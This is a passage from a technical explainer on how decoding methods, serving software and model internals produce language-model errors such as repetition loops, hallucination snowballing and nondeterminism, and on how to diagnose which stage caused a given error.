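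In one of their examples, Llama-3.1-8B is adding up the price of some sports gear and has written "So the cleats cost". The most likely next token is "20", which leads to the correct total of 115. If sampling picks "30" instead, the model continues with "30 - 20 = 10" and ends with a total of 105. The later steps are consistent with the wrong number, much as an explanation written after "A piano" would be consistent with that answer.

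Troshin and colleagues conclude that errors at sensitive positions cause the loss of accuracy. Their case study of 100 correct solutions covers only positions where the most likely token is a whole number. It confirms that some of these positions are risky, but it can't show how much of the total harm they cause, because it leaves out the words in between. Better evidence comes from a small classifier they trained to predict risk from the model's internal vectors. When they took the most likely token at positions it marked as risky and sampled elsewhere, the model combined accuracy and variety better than with min-p alone. The advantage was small at temperatures up to 0.5 and larger above that.

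The model's own uncertainty might identify the risky steps without a classifier. *Sample Smart, Not Hard* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2025) proposes narrowing the choice of tokens when the model is uncertain, whereas min-p and top-p widen it. A wider choice makes sense if many continuations are good, as in a story, but it mostly adds mistakes if the uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge about the next step. The paper's rule, Greedy-Threshold, therefore takes the most likely token whenever that token's probability is below 30%.

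They tested it on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, by taking the most common of 32 sampled answers:

| Rule | GSM8K | Big-Bench-Hard | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 38.6% | 16.2% | 17.3% |
| Greedy-Threshold | 40.6% | 19.4% | 18.2% |
| Dropping all tokens below 5% | 46.7% | 31.6% | 18.3% |

On the first two tests, removing randomness from the least certain steps gave only a fraction of the gain that came from cutting off the tail at every step. For this model, then, much of the harm came from unlikely tokens at steps where it was fairly confident. When a larger Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters, gave its top token more than 80% of the probability, that token matched the reference text 90.7% of the time and the second choice 3.9%. (A good alternative wording counts as a mismatch here, so the second choice is probably better than it looks.)

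The two sets of results are compatible. When sampling includes the tail of unlikely tokens, any step can go wrong. Truncation removes the tail, so the remaining risk lies in the few steps where a wrong token is fairly likely, like the competitor in the worked example. In a summary, these steps would presumably be the names, dates and numbers, but both studies tested only reasoning and exam questions.

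### Samplers that add a bias of their own

In a model that generates text from left to right, plain sampling at T = 1 reproduces the model's probabilities, so it adds randomness without favouring any particular answer. Sampling doesn't always reproduce the model's probabilities in diffusion language models, which start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps. At each step, the sampler selects which blanks to fill as well as what to put in them.

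*Who Gets Unmasked?* (Che, Haque and colleagues, 2026) studied how that decision affects stories about people in 60 occupations. One of the models, LLaDA, gave a 66% probability to a manager being a woman, but with its default sampler, only 21% of its stories about managers had a female protagonist.

The default sampler draws a token for every blank and keeps the drawn tokens with the highest probabilities. Suppose "he" has a 60% probability at some position and "she" has 40%. The sampler is more likely to keep a drawn "he" than a drawn "she". If it draws "she", it will probably leave the blank and draw again at a later step, which gives "he" another chance. Che and colleagues estimate that this multiplies the odds of the more probable option by about 2.3 in LLaDA, which would reduce a 40% option to 22%.

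This can't explain the result for managers, because women were already the more likely option there. A factor of 2.3 would have raised their share from 66% to about 82%. The reversal more likely comes from the order in which the sampler fills in the text. It starts with the positions that have the most confident predictions, and those words tend to make a male protagonist more likely before any pronoun appears. On prompts where LLaDA's probabilities were about even, 55% of protagonists were men when the sampler filled one blank per step and 80% when it filled four. Drawing the pronoun first, from the model's own probabilities, removed the bias, but raising the temperature did not.

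These prompts left the gender open, so a male manager doesn't contradict them. Che and colleagues also used prompts that state a person's pronouns, which test divergence directly. The default sampler did no extra harm with these prompts, because the stated pronoun was usually the majority option already, except when it was a rare one such as "xe". LLaDA used the wrong pronoun for people described as "xe" in 95% of cases, but its probabilities before sampling implied a rate of 96%, so almost all of the error was present before sampling began. Writing the stated pronoun into the text at the first mention of the person reduced the error rate to 58%.

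## Does always choosing the most likely text solve the problem?

A decoder that makes no random draws can't pick an unlikely token by chance. The simplest such method is greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at every step.

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so it picks the faithful token when that token ranks first. But if a spurious association has made a wrong token such as "piano" even slightly more probable, greedy decoding picks the wrong token every time.

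Greedy decoding can also miss the most likely text as a whole. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model can start its answer to the riddle about keys with "A" or "Any":

| First token | Second token | Probability of both |
|---|---|---|
| A (60%) | piano (40%) | 24% |
| A (60%) | locksmith (35%) | 21% |
| A (60%) | keychain (25%) | 15% |
| Any (40%) | locksmith (90%) | 36% |
| Any (40%) | piano (10%) | 4% |

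Greedy decoding picks "A" and then "piano", a sequence with a probability of 24%. "Any locksmith" is more likely, but greedy decoding ruled it out at the first step by picking "A". *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical treatment, describes such sequences as hidden by the greedy choice.

Beam search reduces this problem by keeping the k most likely partial texts, known as the beam. At each step it extends each one with every token in the vocabulary, then keeps the k most likely results. It stops when the most likely text in the beam is complete. With k = 2, it keeps both "A" and "Any" and finds "Any locksmith". With k = 1, it is the same as greedy decoding.

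Beam search doesn't always find the most likely text, because that text may start with tokens that don't make it into the beam, as *Beyond Tokens* (2026) points out. In translation, a beam of 3 to 5 usually gives better results than greedy decoding, but quality falls beyond a certain width, according to *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026). Since a wider beam generally finds more likely text, this drop in quality suggests that the most likely translation isn't always the best one.

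### When the most likely output is empty

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, looked for the cause by finding the truly most likely translation of each sentence. Their search abandons a partial translation once its probability falls below that of the best complete one found so far. This is safe because every further token multiplies the probability by a number below one. These are the results for 2,169 English sentences translated into German, where BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale of 0 to 100:

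| Method | BLEU | Missed the most likely translation | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, k = 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the model's most likely translation was empty. This was true of almost every sentence longer than 40 tokens. Greedy decoding and beam search did well only because they failed to find the most likely translation. With a larger and more carefully tuned model, the most likely translation was still empty for 25.8% of sentences.

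An empty translation can be the most likely one partly because longer
texts tend to have lower probabilities. If each of the 20 tokens in a good translation has a probability of 80%, the whole translation has a probability of only 1.2%, so an empty translation with a probability of 2% would be more likely. The probability of translating a long sentence well is also split among many good translations, while there is only one empty translation.

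*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) argues that even a perfect model would have this problem. Suppose that a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, and that a fraction ε of the training examples contain one of ten equally common bad texts instead. A perfect model gives each bad text a probability of ε/10 and each good abstract a probability of (1 − ε)/2¹⁰⁰. A bad text is therefore the most likely output unless ε is below about 8 × 10⁻³⁰, although sampling from the same model would almost never produce one when ε is small.

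Other kinds of noise harm sampling instead. If the training data consists of 100-word stories in which each word has a 10% chance of being misspelled, a sampled story contains ten misspellings on average, while the most likely story contains none.

Yoshida and colleagues also ran exact searches on three versions of LLaMA-7B, using 1,000 instructions. The most likely output was empty for 70.7% of instructions with the original model, but for only 16% with Alpaca and 7.7% with Guanaco, two versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. LLaMA's non-empty outputs often repeated the prompt, and Guanaco's often copied part of it.

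There don't appear to be comparable results for current models, so it is unclear whether their most likely output is ever empty. The question matters little in practice, because neither greedy decoding nor beam search with a beam size of ten produced an empty translation in Stahlberg and Byrne's test.

### Repetition

The other classic failure is repetition, and current models still show it. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 Large continue 5,000 web documents for up to 200 tokens. They counted a text as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times. This happened in 73.7% of texts with greedy decoding and 28.9% with a beam of 16, but in only 0.2% with plain sampling and 0.3% of human texts. Each repetition of a phrase made the next one more likely. In one example, beam search continued a story about unicorns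 in the Andes by repeating the name of a Mexican university over and over.

Human text contains many tokens that a model considers fairly unlikely. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that this is because people avoid stating the obvious. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a statistical reason. If a process independently generates letters that are each A with 80% probability and B with 20%, the most likely sequence of 100 letters is all As. But a typical sequence has about 80 As, and the chance of getting all As is about one in five billion.

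*Repetition In Repetition Out* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2023) found that models also repeat themselves more when their training text contains more repetition. Hiding some of the repeated words from attention during training greatly reduced the problem.

Reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer, have made the problem prominent again. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested open reasoning models on problems from a high-school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same long phrase at least 20 times. Some of the models were distilled, meaning they were trained on the output of another model, called the teacher. With greedy decoding, a distilled Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of responses, and one with 32 billion looped in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped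 in 30%, but its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in only 4%, so imitation of the teacher alone can't explain the student's looping.

To study the cause, Pipis and colleagues trained a small transformer on a maze in which five routes leave a central starting point and one leads to the goal. At each step, the walks in the training data moved toward the goal with 70% probability and returned to the start with 30%. The model couldn't learn to identify the right route, so it should split the 70% among all five, giving each 14%. Returning to the start, at 30%, is then the most likely single action, although the model is more likely to take one of the five routes than to return. With greedy decoding, the model repeatedly returned to the start and reached the goal in only 5.5% of cases, compared with the 20% expected from picking a route at random.

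Greedy decoding can be less accurate than sampling. *Beyond Sharpening* (2026) reports that a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 61.7% of test problems with greedy decoding and 73.3% at a temperature of 0.6, because greedy responses tended to loop or reach the length limit. In models without extended reasoning, however, La Rosa found that responses reached the limit at high temperatures. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* recommends a temperature of 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping.

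Some current models loop even with sampling. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, asked Google's Gemma 4 models for long factual lists at a temperature of 0.7. When asked for the 88 constellations, the smallest model once got most of the first 47 right and then wrote "Volans" for the remaining 41. It looped in seven of eight attempts at this prompt with extended reasoning off.

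A repetition penalty, which makes tokens less likely once they have appeared, can reduce such loops but also suppresses correct repetition. A strong penalty led a Gemma model to replace the valid programming command "writeln!" with "writable!", which does not exist, and to produce refusals such as "I cannot help with thus".

### Training on correct text, generating from its own

Ji and colleagues' survey listed exposure bias as a cause of hallucination. Exposure bias is the mismatch between training, when a model continues correct text, and generation, when it continues its own output, which may contain mistakes unlike anything in the training text.

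A common back-of-the-envelope estimate makes long outputs look hopeless. If each token is wrong with probability ε, the chance of at least one error in n tokens is

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.01 and n = 200, this is 87%. But the formula assumes errors are independent. Suppose a tenth of prompts are hard and have an error rate of 10% per token, while the rest have no errors. The average is still 1%, but only about 10% of responses contain an error. Real errors do cluster on hard prompts. OpenThinker3-1.5B, for example, looped on 51% of its attempts at the hardest problems and 13% of those at the easiest.

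The formula also treats every error as permanent. If the model later corrected nine out of ten errors, the chance that at least one remained would fall to 18%. The formula covers only whether a first error occurs, so it doesn't describe exposure bias, which concerns what happens afterward.

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, set limits on this later damage. Let ε now be a model's average error per token after correct text, T the number of tokens and R the total error when the model continues its own text. Then

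Tε ≤ R ≤ T²ε

The lower limit on R applies when mistakes have no effect on later tokens, and the upper limit applies when each mistake can spoil everything that follows. With ε = 0.001 and T = 200, these limits are 0.2 and 40.

In one experiment, the smallest GPT-2 model continued Wikipedia passages to a length of up to 512 tokens, and a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia stood in for an ideal model. The total error exceeded the lower limit by 61% with greedy decoding, 70% with beam search, 39% with plain sampling and 25% with sampling at a temperature of 1.2.

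Arora and colleagues describe the error's growth with length as nearly quadratic, but the growth was modest. At 500 tokens, the observed error was at most about 1.7 times the lower limit, while the upper limit is 500 times the lower limit. Text with the lowest score can still be inaccurate. In the sample at a temperature of 1.2, General Grant is arrested at the "Battle of Camp Amish", which never took place.

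Translation provides better evidence of a link to prompt divergence. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, trained German-to-English models on medical text and tested them on other subjects. Between 33% and 35% of the translations on other subjects were fluent but unrelated to the source, compared with 1% to 2% for medical text. One model translated a line from the Koran about not listening to those who deny the truth as "Do not drive or use machines." The first two words fit the source, but the rest looks like a warning from a medicine leaflet.

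The probabilities show how this can happen. On unfamiliar subjects, the model clearly favoured the correct translation over a random medical sentence only for the first few tokens. After that, it gave the two similar probabilities, so a translation that started wrongly could continue that way with little further penalty. This also helps explain why wider beams do harm. They are more likely to keep a translation that starts wrongly, and its total probability can then catch up with that of the correct one.

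| Beam width | Hallucinated, ordinary training | Hallucinated, minimum risk training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (greedy) | 27% | 24% |
| 4 | 33% | 26% |
| 50 | 39% | 32% |

In minimum risk training, the model generates several translations of each sentence and is trained to prefer those closest to the reference. This removes exposure bias because the model learns from its own output. Most of the hallucinations remained, so exposure bias can be only part of the cause. Even the improvement may not come from removing exposure bias, because the method also changes the training objective. The low hallucination rate on medical text suggests that exposure bias causes hallucinations mainly when the input is unfamiliar.

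Many current models also learn from their own output through reinforcement learning. This should reduce exposure bias, but it doesn't reliably prevent loops. Pipis and colleagues found that reinforcement learning had little effect on looping in Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models.

### Justifying an early mistake

An early error can also lead a model to make claims that it would otherwise reject. Zhang, Press and colleagues called this snowballing in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023) and tested it with three sets of 500 yes/no questions. One set asked whether a number is prime, and another whether a US senator from a given state had attended a given college. The third listed twelve flights and asked whether they connect two cities, so any invented flight contradicts the prompt.

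ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave their answer in the first token more than 95% of the time, before working through the problem. On average, ChatGPT was right 39.9% of the time and GPT-4 16.6%, and both justified their wrong answers with false claims. For instance, GPT-4 said that 9,677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9,685. When the researchers asked about such claims in a new conversation, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%.

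These questions need several steps of computation, but a model that starts with "Yes" or "No" has to answer before writing out any of those steps. The text that follows is likely to justify that answer, as with "A piano". In Sun and colleagues' terms, the wrong text strengthens the association with further wrong output.

The figures probably overstate the effect somewhat. All the questions in a set have the same correct answer, so a bias toward the other answer would lower accuracy sharply, much like the shifted threshold in the logic task. When a model checked a false claim, the correct reply was usually "no", so a bias toward "no" would also make it seem good at spotting its errors.

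Raising the temperature to 0.6 or 0.9 made little difference. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question helped far more. The models' error rates were then 0% on the senator questions, at most 10% on the prime-number questions and at most 30% on the flight questions. But one mistake in the reasoning could still lead to others. In one flight problem, ChatGPT stated that three flights left a city when there were only two, and then made up the third.

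### Correcting course

Zhang and colleagues saw GPT-4 admit and revise a mistake in only a few cases. Reasoning models do this much more often, because their training examples include restarts and changes of approach. In their chains of thought, these models can recover from an early mistake, but they sometimes identify a mistake without correcting it.

Pipis and colleagues give an example in which OpenThinker3-1.5B got stuck repeating a fact about two-letter words. They gave its unproductive text, up to the start of the final loop, to the stronger QwQ-32B, which continued without looping and made substantial progress, even with greedy decoding. In another example, the small model made an error in a divisibility problem, reached a contradiction and started again, then repeated the same error and contradiction several times.

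A second version of the maze shows how decoding affects such restarts. Each training walk followed one of the five routes at random and returned to the start if it was wrong, so the model had many chances to correct itself. It reached the goal in only 44% of cases with greedy decoding, but in about 99% with sampling. The model had learned slightly unequal probabilities for the five routes, so greedy decoding kept choosing the same ones.

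The errors were also correlated from one attempt to the next. With greedy decoding, the most likely action at the central point was the same on 80% of consecutive visits. The second most likely action was the same on 60%, although the model had never taken it and so could not have been copying its earlier choice. When the model was trained on walks that favoured untried routes, greedy decoding reached the goal every time.

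Sampling helps only if the model gives the right alternative a reasonable probability. When Lazaridis and colleagues edited the weights of the two largest Gemma 4 models to suppress word-for-word loops, many long responses turned into endless self-correction. One model generated thousands of tokens about the title of a single television episode, including "I am looping", without reaching an answer. Responses to requests for a seahorse emoji followed a similar pattern. The researchers suggest that the model's knowledge of the title was too imprecise, which neither a restart nor a different decoding rule can fix.

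None of these experiments measured how often corrections succeed on everyday prompts. The mazes are far simpler than real reasoning, and the contest examples are single cases.

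## How can one find out which stage produced a given error?

Most of the experiments so far began with a suspected cause and measured the errors it produced. Someone with a single wrong response has to work backwards from the error to its cause. Suppose a chatbot has answered "A piano" to the riddle about something that has keys and can open locks. The error could come from encoding, readout, decoding or a fault in the software that runs the model. It makes sense to check the software first, because a fault there can look like an error at any of the three stages.

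### Faults in the serving software

Serving software assembles the text that the model receives, runs the network and picks the tokens. In September 2025, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* described how faults in this software had degraded Claude's replies for several weeks. One faulty configuration occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that hardly fit the context, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in replies to English prompts.

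Another fault could remove the most likely token from consideration. Some parts of the system used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different tokens first. Engineers had found this in December 2024 and added a workaround for temperature zero. When they rewrote the code in August 2025 and removed the workaround, they exposed a second problem, in a fast approximate method for finding the top tokens. The method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together).

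If "locksmith" ranks first and "piano" second, losing the top token produces "A piano" even at temperature zero. On a single try, this looks like an encoding error. Repeating the prompt can expose the fault, because the same prompt might work on one request and fail on the next. Trying another host can also help, since neither of these faults affected the versions of Claude that Amazon and Google offer. The repeats should be in new conversations, because a third fault sent some requests to the wrong type of server, and follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server.

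The model may also have received a different prompt from the one the user had in mind. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) gives two examples from its coding tool. After a session was idle for over an hour, a bug deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn, which made the model seem forgetful and repetitive. Later, the company added an instruction to keep final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail, and to write even less between tool calls. One evaluation then showed a 3% drop. The model may have responded faithfully to the text it received.

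People who run open models themselves face similar problems. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran five models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on five serving programs and a reference implementation, always taking the most likely token. The largest gap was on GSM8K, where a distilled DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters scored 78.5% with the reference implementation and 61.9% with Ollama.

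Most of this gap had simple causes. Ollama added an extra start-of-text token, and removing it raised the score by 7.4 points. Ollama also applied a repetition penalty by default, and turning that off raised the score by 11.7 points. The two gains add up to more than the gap, so they probably overlap. Differences in how the programs do arithmetic shifted some scores by a few points, but in no consistent direction.

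Comparing average scores can miss many changed answers. Ollama and the reference implementation gave different answers to 27% of the GSM8K questions, although their accuracies differed by only 16.6 percentage points.

*What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference* (Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues, 2026) compared five frameworks on three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Even without random sampling, Llama-3.2-1B's scores differed from the reference by an average of 5.5 points with Ollama and 4.9 with LangChain. LangChain used the same engine and weights as the reference, so the 4.9-point difference must come from how it handles prompts. Gemma-3-1B's scores hardly changed with any framework.

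Masoudian and colleagues attribute about 39% of the variance that users see under default settings to the framework itself. They divide the variance between frameworks without random sampling (0.00074) by the variance when each framework uses its own defaults (0.00190). This split is rough because the framework and the settings may interact. Some of the remaining variance comes from different default limits on response length. One framework stopped after 16 new tokens, three stopped after 20, and Ollama had no limit. Giving all of them the same limit, with the other defaults unchanged, lowered the variance to 0.00118. A response that covers only half of a request may have been cut off by such a limit.

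One can test for these faults by inspecting the exact tokens the model receives, setting every decoding parameter explicitly and running the prompt through a reference implementation. If "A piano" disappears, the original setup contributed to the error. If it remains, the serving software is probably not the cause, unless both setups share a mistake, such as a wrongly formatted prompt.

### Rounding and near-ties

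A hosted model that is working correctly can give different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. In 2025, Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced this to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change a sum. With three significant digits, (1230 + 4) + 4 gives 1230, because each step rounds down, but 1230 + (4 + 4) gives 1240. The order in which chips add numbers is affected by the batch size, which depends on how many other people are using the server. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different logits at busy and quiet times.

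Thinking Machines found that in ordinary text generation, a server that processes exactly the same batch again gets exactly the same result. A user's results can still vary because the user doesn't control which other requests are in the batch. In this setting, the variation doesn't come from parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order, which is a popular explanation.

To measure the effect, the company gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company replaced the relevant operations with versions that add in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a test with a smaller model, the replacements increased generation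 time from 26 seconds to 42.

Rounding can change a greedy choice only when two tokens are nearly tied. In most of Pape and colleagues' tests, the log-probability of the top token differed from the reference by less than 0.01 on average. If "piano" leads "locksmith" by one logit, a difference that small can't change the answer. So when a one-word answer varies at temperature zero, either the right and wrong answers are nearly tied or the serving software has a fault.

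Long responses are more vulnerable because a near-tie between tokens at any of thousands of steps can change the rest of the text. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that differences in batch size and in the type and number of chips changed the accuracy of the same distilled DeepSeek model by up to 9% and the length of its responses by up to 9,000 tokens.

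### Resampling

If the serving software seems sound, the next test is to resend the prompt many times with the original settings and count how often the error returns. The count should exclude the original response, because its error prompted the test. With 20 repeats, an error that never returns probably occurs in fewer than 14% of responses, and one that returns every time probably occurs in more than 86% (each at 95% confidence).

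Comparing these samples with greedy output gives four possible results:

| | Most samples are right | Most samples are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Greedy output is right** | An unlucky draw | Settings that let in too many poor tokens, or many competing wrong answers |
| **Greedy output is wrong** | A poor greedy path, such as a loop | Probabilities that favour the error |

In the top left cell, the model ranked the right answer first, but a random draw picked a wrong one. Decoding is the main cause, but not the only one, because the model also gave the wrong answer enough probability to be drawn.

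Llama-3.1-8B at a temperature of 1.3 belongs in the top right cell because most of its sampled text was incoherent. Here, too, the software is a possible cause to rule out. La Rosa ran a smaller model from the same family, Llama-3.2-3B, through two serving programs. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, the model's GSM8K score fell by 38 points with one program and 40 with the other, so the choice of program did not cause the drop.

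Greedy output alone can be misleading, as the bottom left cell shows. In the earlier example where an answer can start with "A" or "Any", greedy decoding always gives the wrong answer, "A piano". But the two sequences that end in "locksmith" have a combined probability of 57%, against 28% for the two that end in "piano", so most samples would be right.

An error in the bottom right cell comes from the probabilities themselves, so it arose in encoding or readout, but resampling can't show which. Agreement between the samples is no sign that the answer is right, since spurious correlations also produce consistent answers.

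Lowering the temperature provides a similar test when greedy decoding isn't available. Suppose the only possible answers are "locksmith" and "piano", and their logits differ by 1. If "locksmith" has the higher logit, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces the share of "piano" from 27% to 12%. If "piano" has the higher logit, its share rises from 73% to 88%. The direction of the change shows which answer ranks first, at least when the choice depends on a single token.

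These comparisons require knowing the original temperature, and defaults vary. La Rosa lists a default of 0.6 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.8 for the serving program llama.cpp, and 1.0 for OpenAI's and Anthropic's interfaces. Mistral suggests 0.15 for its instruction-tuned models. Someone who copies a prompt from one tool to another without setting the temperature may sample from a different distribution.

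In a long response, it also helps to find out where the error became likely. If the interface lets the model continue a partial response, one can cut the text at several points and sample the rest from each. Suppose the wrong total appears in 5% of continuations from before "So the cleats cost 30" and in 95% of those from after it. Then the wrong total was mostly caused by sampling "30", and the later mistakes followed from it. If the error rate is already 95% when the model starts from the prompt alone, the prompt is the thing to check.

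### Varying the prompt

If nearly every sample contains the error, changing the prompt can show which words cause it. One could reword the riddle to keep its meaning without resembling the famous version, such as by asking who carries keys and uses them to open locks. If the model stops answering "piano", the familiar wording probably triggered the error. But one edit isn't enough, because almost any change to a prompt can alter the answer a little.

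Sun and colleagues automated this kind of test to find the subsequence of a prompt that is most strongly associated with a given error. For the singer from New York whom the model calls Elton John, their algorithm works like this:

1. It makes 512 variations of the prompt. In each one, it picks tokens at random and replaces them with tokens that have similar embeddings. "Born" might become "died", "founded" or "married".
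2. It runs the model on every variation and records whether "Elton John" appears in the response.
3. It uses these results to estimate Ψ, the strength of the association with the error, for each token of the original prompt.
4. It keeps the 20 best tokens, extends each with every other token of the prompt, scores the results and again keeps the best 20. It repeats this until the scores stop improving.

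The last step is a beam search over subsequences of the prompt instead of possible responses. A 30-token prompt has about a billion subsequences, which is too many to test them all.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the error "Elton John" appears in 25% of the variations overall, but in 75% of those that still contain "successful singer" and "El". That subsequence has a Ψ of ln 3, or about 1.1. If the error also appears in 25% of the variations that still contain "New York", those words have a Ψ of zero.

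Scores for long subsequences can be unreliable because few variations contain them. If the algorithm replaces half of the tokens, a two-token subsequence stays intact in about 128 of the 512 variations, but an eight-token subsequence stays intact in only about two.

The usual way to find influential words is attribution, which scores each token by its effect on the output for one particular prompt. Sun and colleagues compared their algorithm with four such methods. Each method had to select half of the prompt's tokens. The researchers then surrounded the selected tokens with other text, including random tokens and sentences written by another model, and measured how often the original error came back:

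| Method | Llama, 70 billion parameters | Olmo, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 19.8% | 24.0% |
| LIME | 15.9% | 19.1% |
| Gradient SHAP | 19.2% | 27.5% |
| ReAgent | too slow to finish | 23.7% |
| Subsequence tracing | 46.5% | 42.5% |

The comparison favours subsequence tracing because it tests whether words reproduce an error in new contexts, which is what the algorithm searches for. The other methods identify which words mattered in the original prompt. Both results are useful for diagnosis, since a trigger that works in many contexts suggests a general association, but an error can also depend on a combination of words that occurs in only one prompt.

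The algorithm can also help with models whose weights are secret, because it mainly requires their responses. It also uses embeddings to choose replacement tokens, but these could presumably come from another model. In one example, a user gave GPT-4o the web address of a scientific paper and asked for a summary. GPT-4o could not open the page and described a different, famous paper about a training method called Adam. The trigger consisted mostly of pieces of the address, including the first digits of the paper's number. GPT-4o still named the Adam paper when the researchers kept these pieces and replaced the rest with nonsense or with a sentence about a cat jumping over the moon.

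When a model's training text is public, one can also check how often documents with the trigger contain the wrong answer, as Sun and colleagues did for Olmo-7B. To diagnose a single error, one would need to know how often those documents contain the right answer too, since a famous name occurs in many documents of every kind. The search counts a document even if the trigger and the answer are thousands of words apart and nothing in the text connects them.

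A trigger shows which words push the model towards the error, but not how the model processed the words that should have prevented it. The model may never have used "born in New York", or it may have represented the birthplace correctly and still given Elton John a higher logit. Distinguishing these cases requires access to the model's internal vectors.

### Following a meaning through the layers

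*Distributional Semantics Tracing* (Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to find the layer where an answer starts to go wrong. In the paper's main example, the word "river" in the prompt shows that "bank" means a riverbank, but Qwen3-0.6B answers as if it meant a financial institution.

The method builds a small map of words for each layer. It first applies the logit lens at the last position of the prompt, where the model is about to answer, and uses the few highest-scoring words as the points of the map. At layer 15, these words included "river" and "water". By layers 23 and 27, "money" and "finance" dominated.

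The method then draws arrows between the words. To draw the arrows from a word v, it finds the prompt token whose vector at that layer gives v its highest score, replaces that token with an unrelated one and runs the model again. The strength of the arrow from v to another word w is the resulting drop in the output probability of w:

Ω(v ⇒ w) = P(w | original prompt) − P(w | altered prompt)

If replacing the prompt token linked to "finance" lowers the probability of "money" from 50% to 10%, the arrow from "finance" to "money" has a strength of 0.4. The formula uses the concept "finance" only to choose which token to replace, so if "finance" and "loan" are both linked to the token "bank", their arrows to "money" are identical. Bhatia and colleagues interpret such arrows as support between concepts inside the model, but the arrows show only how prompt tokens affect the output.

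A single number tracks the shift from layer to layer. The contextual alignment score, or CAS, compares the vector at the last position (h) with the readout direction of each word on the map (u):

CAS = Σ |cos(h, u)| over words that fit the context / Σ |cos(h, u)| over all words on the map

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If "river" and "water" have cosines of 0.3 each and "money" has 0.15, the CAS is 0.6/0.75 = 0.8. Bhatia and colleagues say the meaning inverts when the score falls below 0.8, but "inverts" is an odd word for this because the river words still account for four fifths of the total at that point. They also mark the layer where the decline begins and the layer after which the score stays low.

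### How strong is the evidence for drift?

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that hallucinations arise from drift, in which associations from the training text gradually pull the vector away from the meaning that the prompt supports. In another of their examples, similar to the Elton John error, a prompt describes Elon Ganor, a little-known technology entrepreneur and photo artist, and the model names Elon Musk.

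They tested their method against nine others on four models, using the ambiguous words and altered facts that Lepori and colleagues had collected. They turned each method's output into a short explanation of the error, and a language model rated how faithfully the explanation described what the tested model had done. Their method averaged 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. Causal tracing, which changes internal vectors and measures the effect on the output, came second with 0.59. Subsequence tracing scored 0.56, the plain logit lens 0.49 and attention weights 0.23.

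The judge model received the prompt, the model's answer, the right answer and the explanation, but none of the model's internal vectors. Its instructions were to give higher ratings to explanations that cite the relevant words and describe a plausible mechanism. It could therefore assess whether an explanation was convincing, but not whether it was true. Bhatia and colleagues report that five judge models largely agreed, and that a small, informal human study gave similar ratings. The ratings are therefore consistent, but the human raters couldn't see the vectors either.

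The four models had between 135 million and about 1 billion parameters, far fewer than current commercial models have. An appendix reports tests of the method on other kinds of hallucination in two Gemma models. It scored 0.66 on the one with 2 billion parameters and 0.79 on the one with 9 billion. The explanations may therefore hold in somewhat larger models, but Bhatia and colleagues demonstrate the drift itself only in the four small ones.

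Their main evidence for drift is that the CAS at the final layer predicts errors, with a correlation of −0.863. This evidence is weaker than the correlation suggests, because the model computes its answer by comparing the final vector with the readout directions, and the CAS makes the same comparison. If the vector is closer to "money" than to "river", the model will almost certainly give a financial answer. A score from an early or middle layer would be a better test, because it could show that drift comes before the error.

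The river words at layer 15 may also appear simply because "river" is in the prompt. A middle layer may favour words from the prompt without having resolved a meaning. Bhatia and colleagues also did not check whether the training text contains the correlations that supposedly cause the drift, although one of the four models comes from the OLMo family, whose training text is public.

Activation patching would test the account more directly. One could replace the last position's vector at a later layer with its vector from a layer where river words still dominate. If drift between the two layers causes the error, the answer should change, while an equally large random change to the vector should have little effect. Replacing words in the prompt, as the method does, can't show whether the drift causes the error, because it alters the computation from the first layer on.

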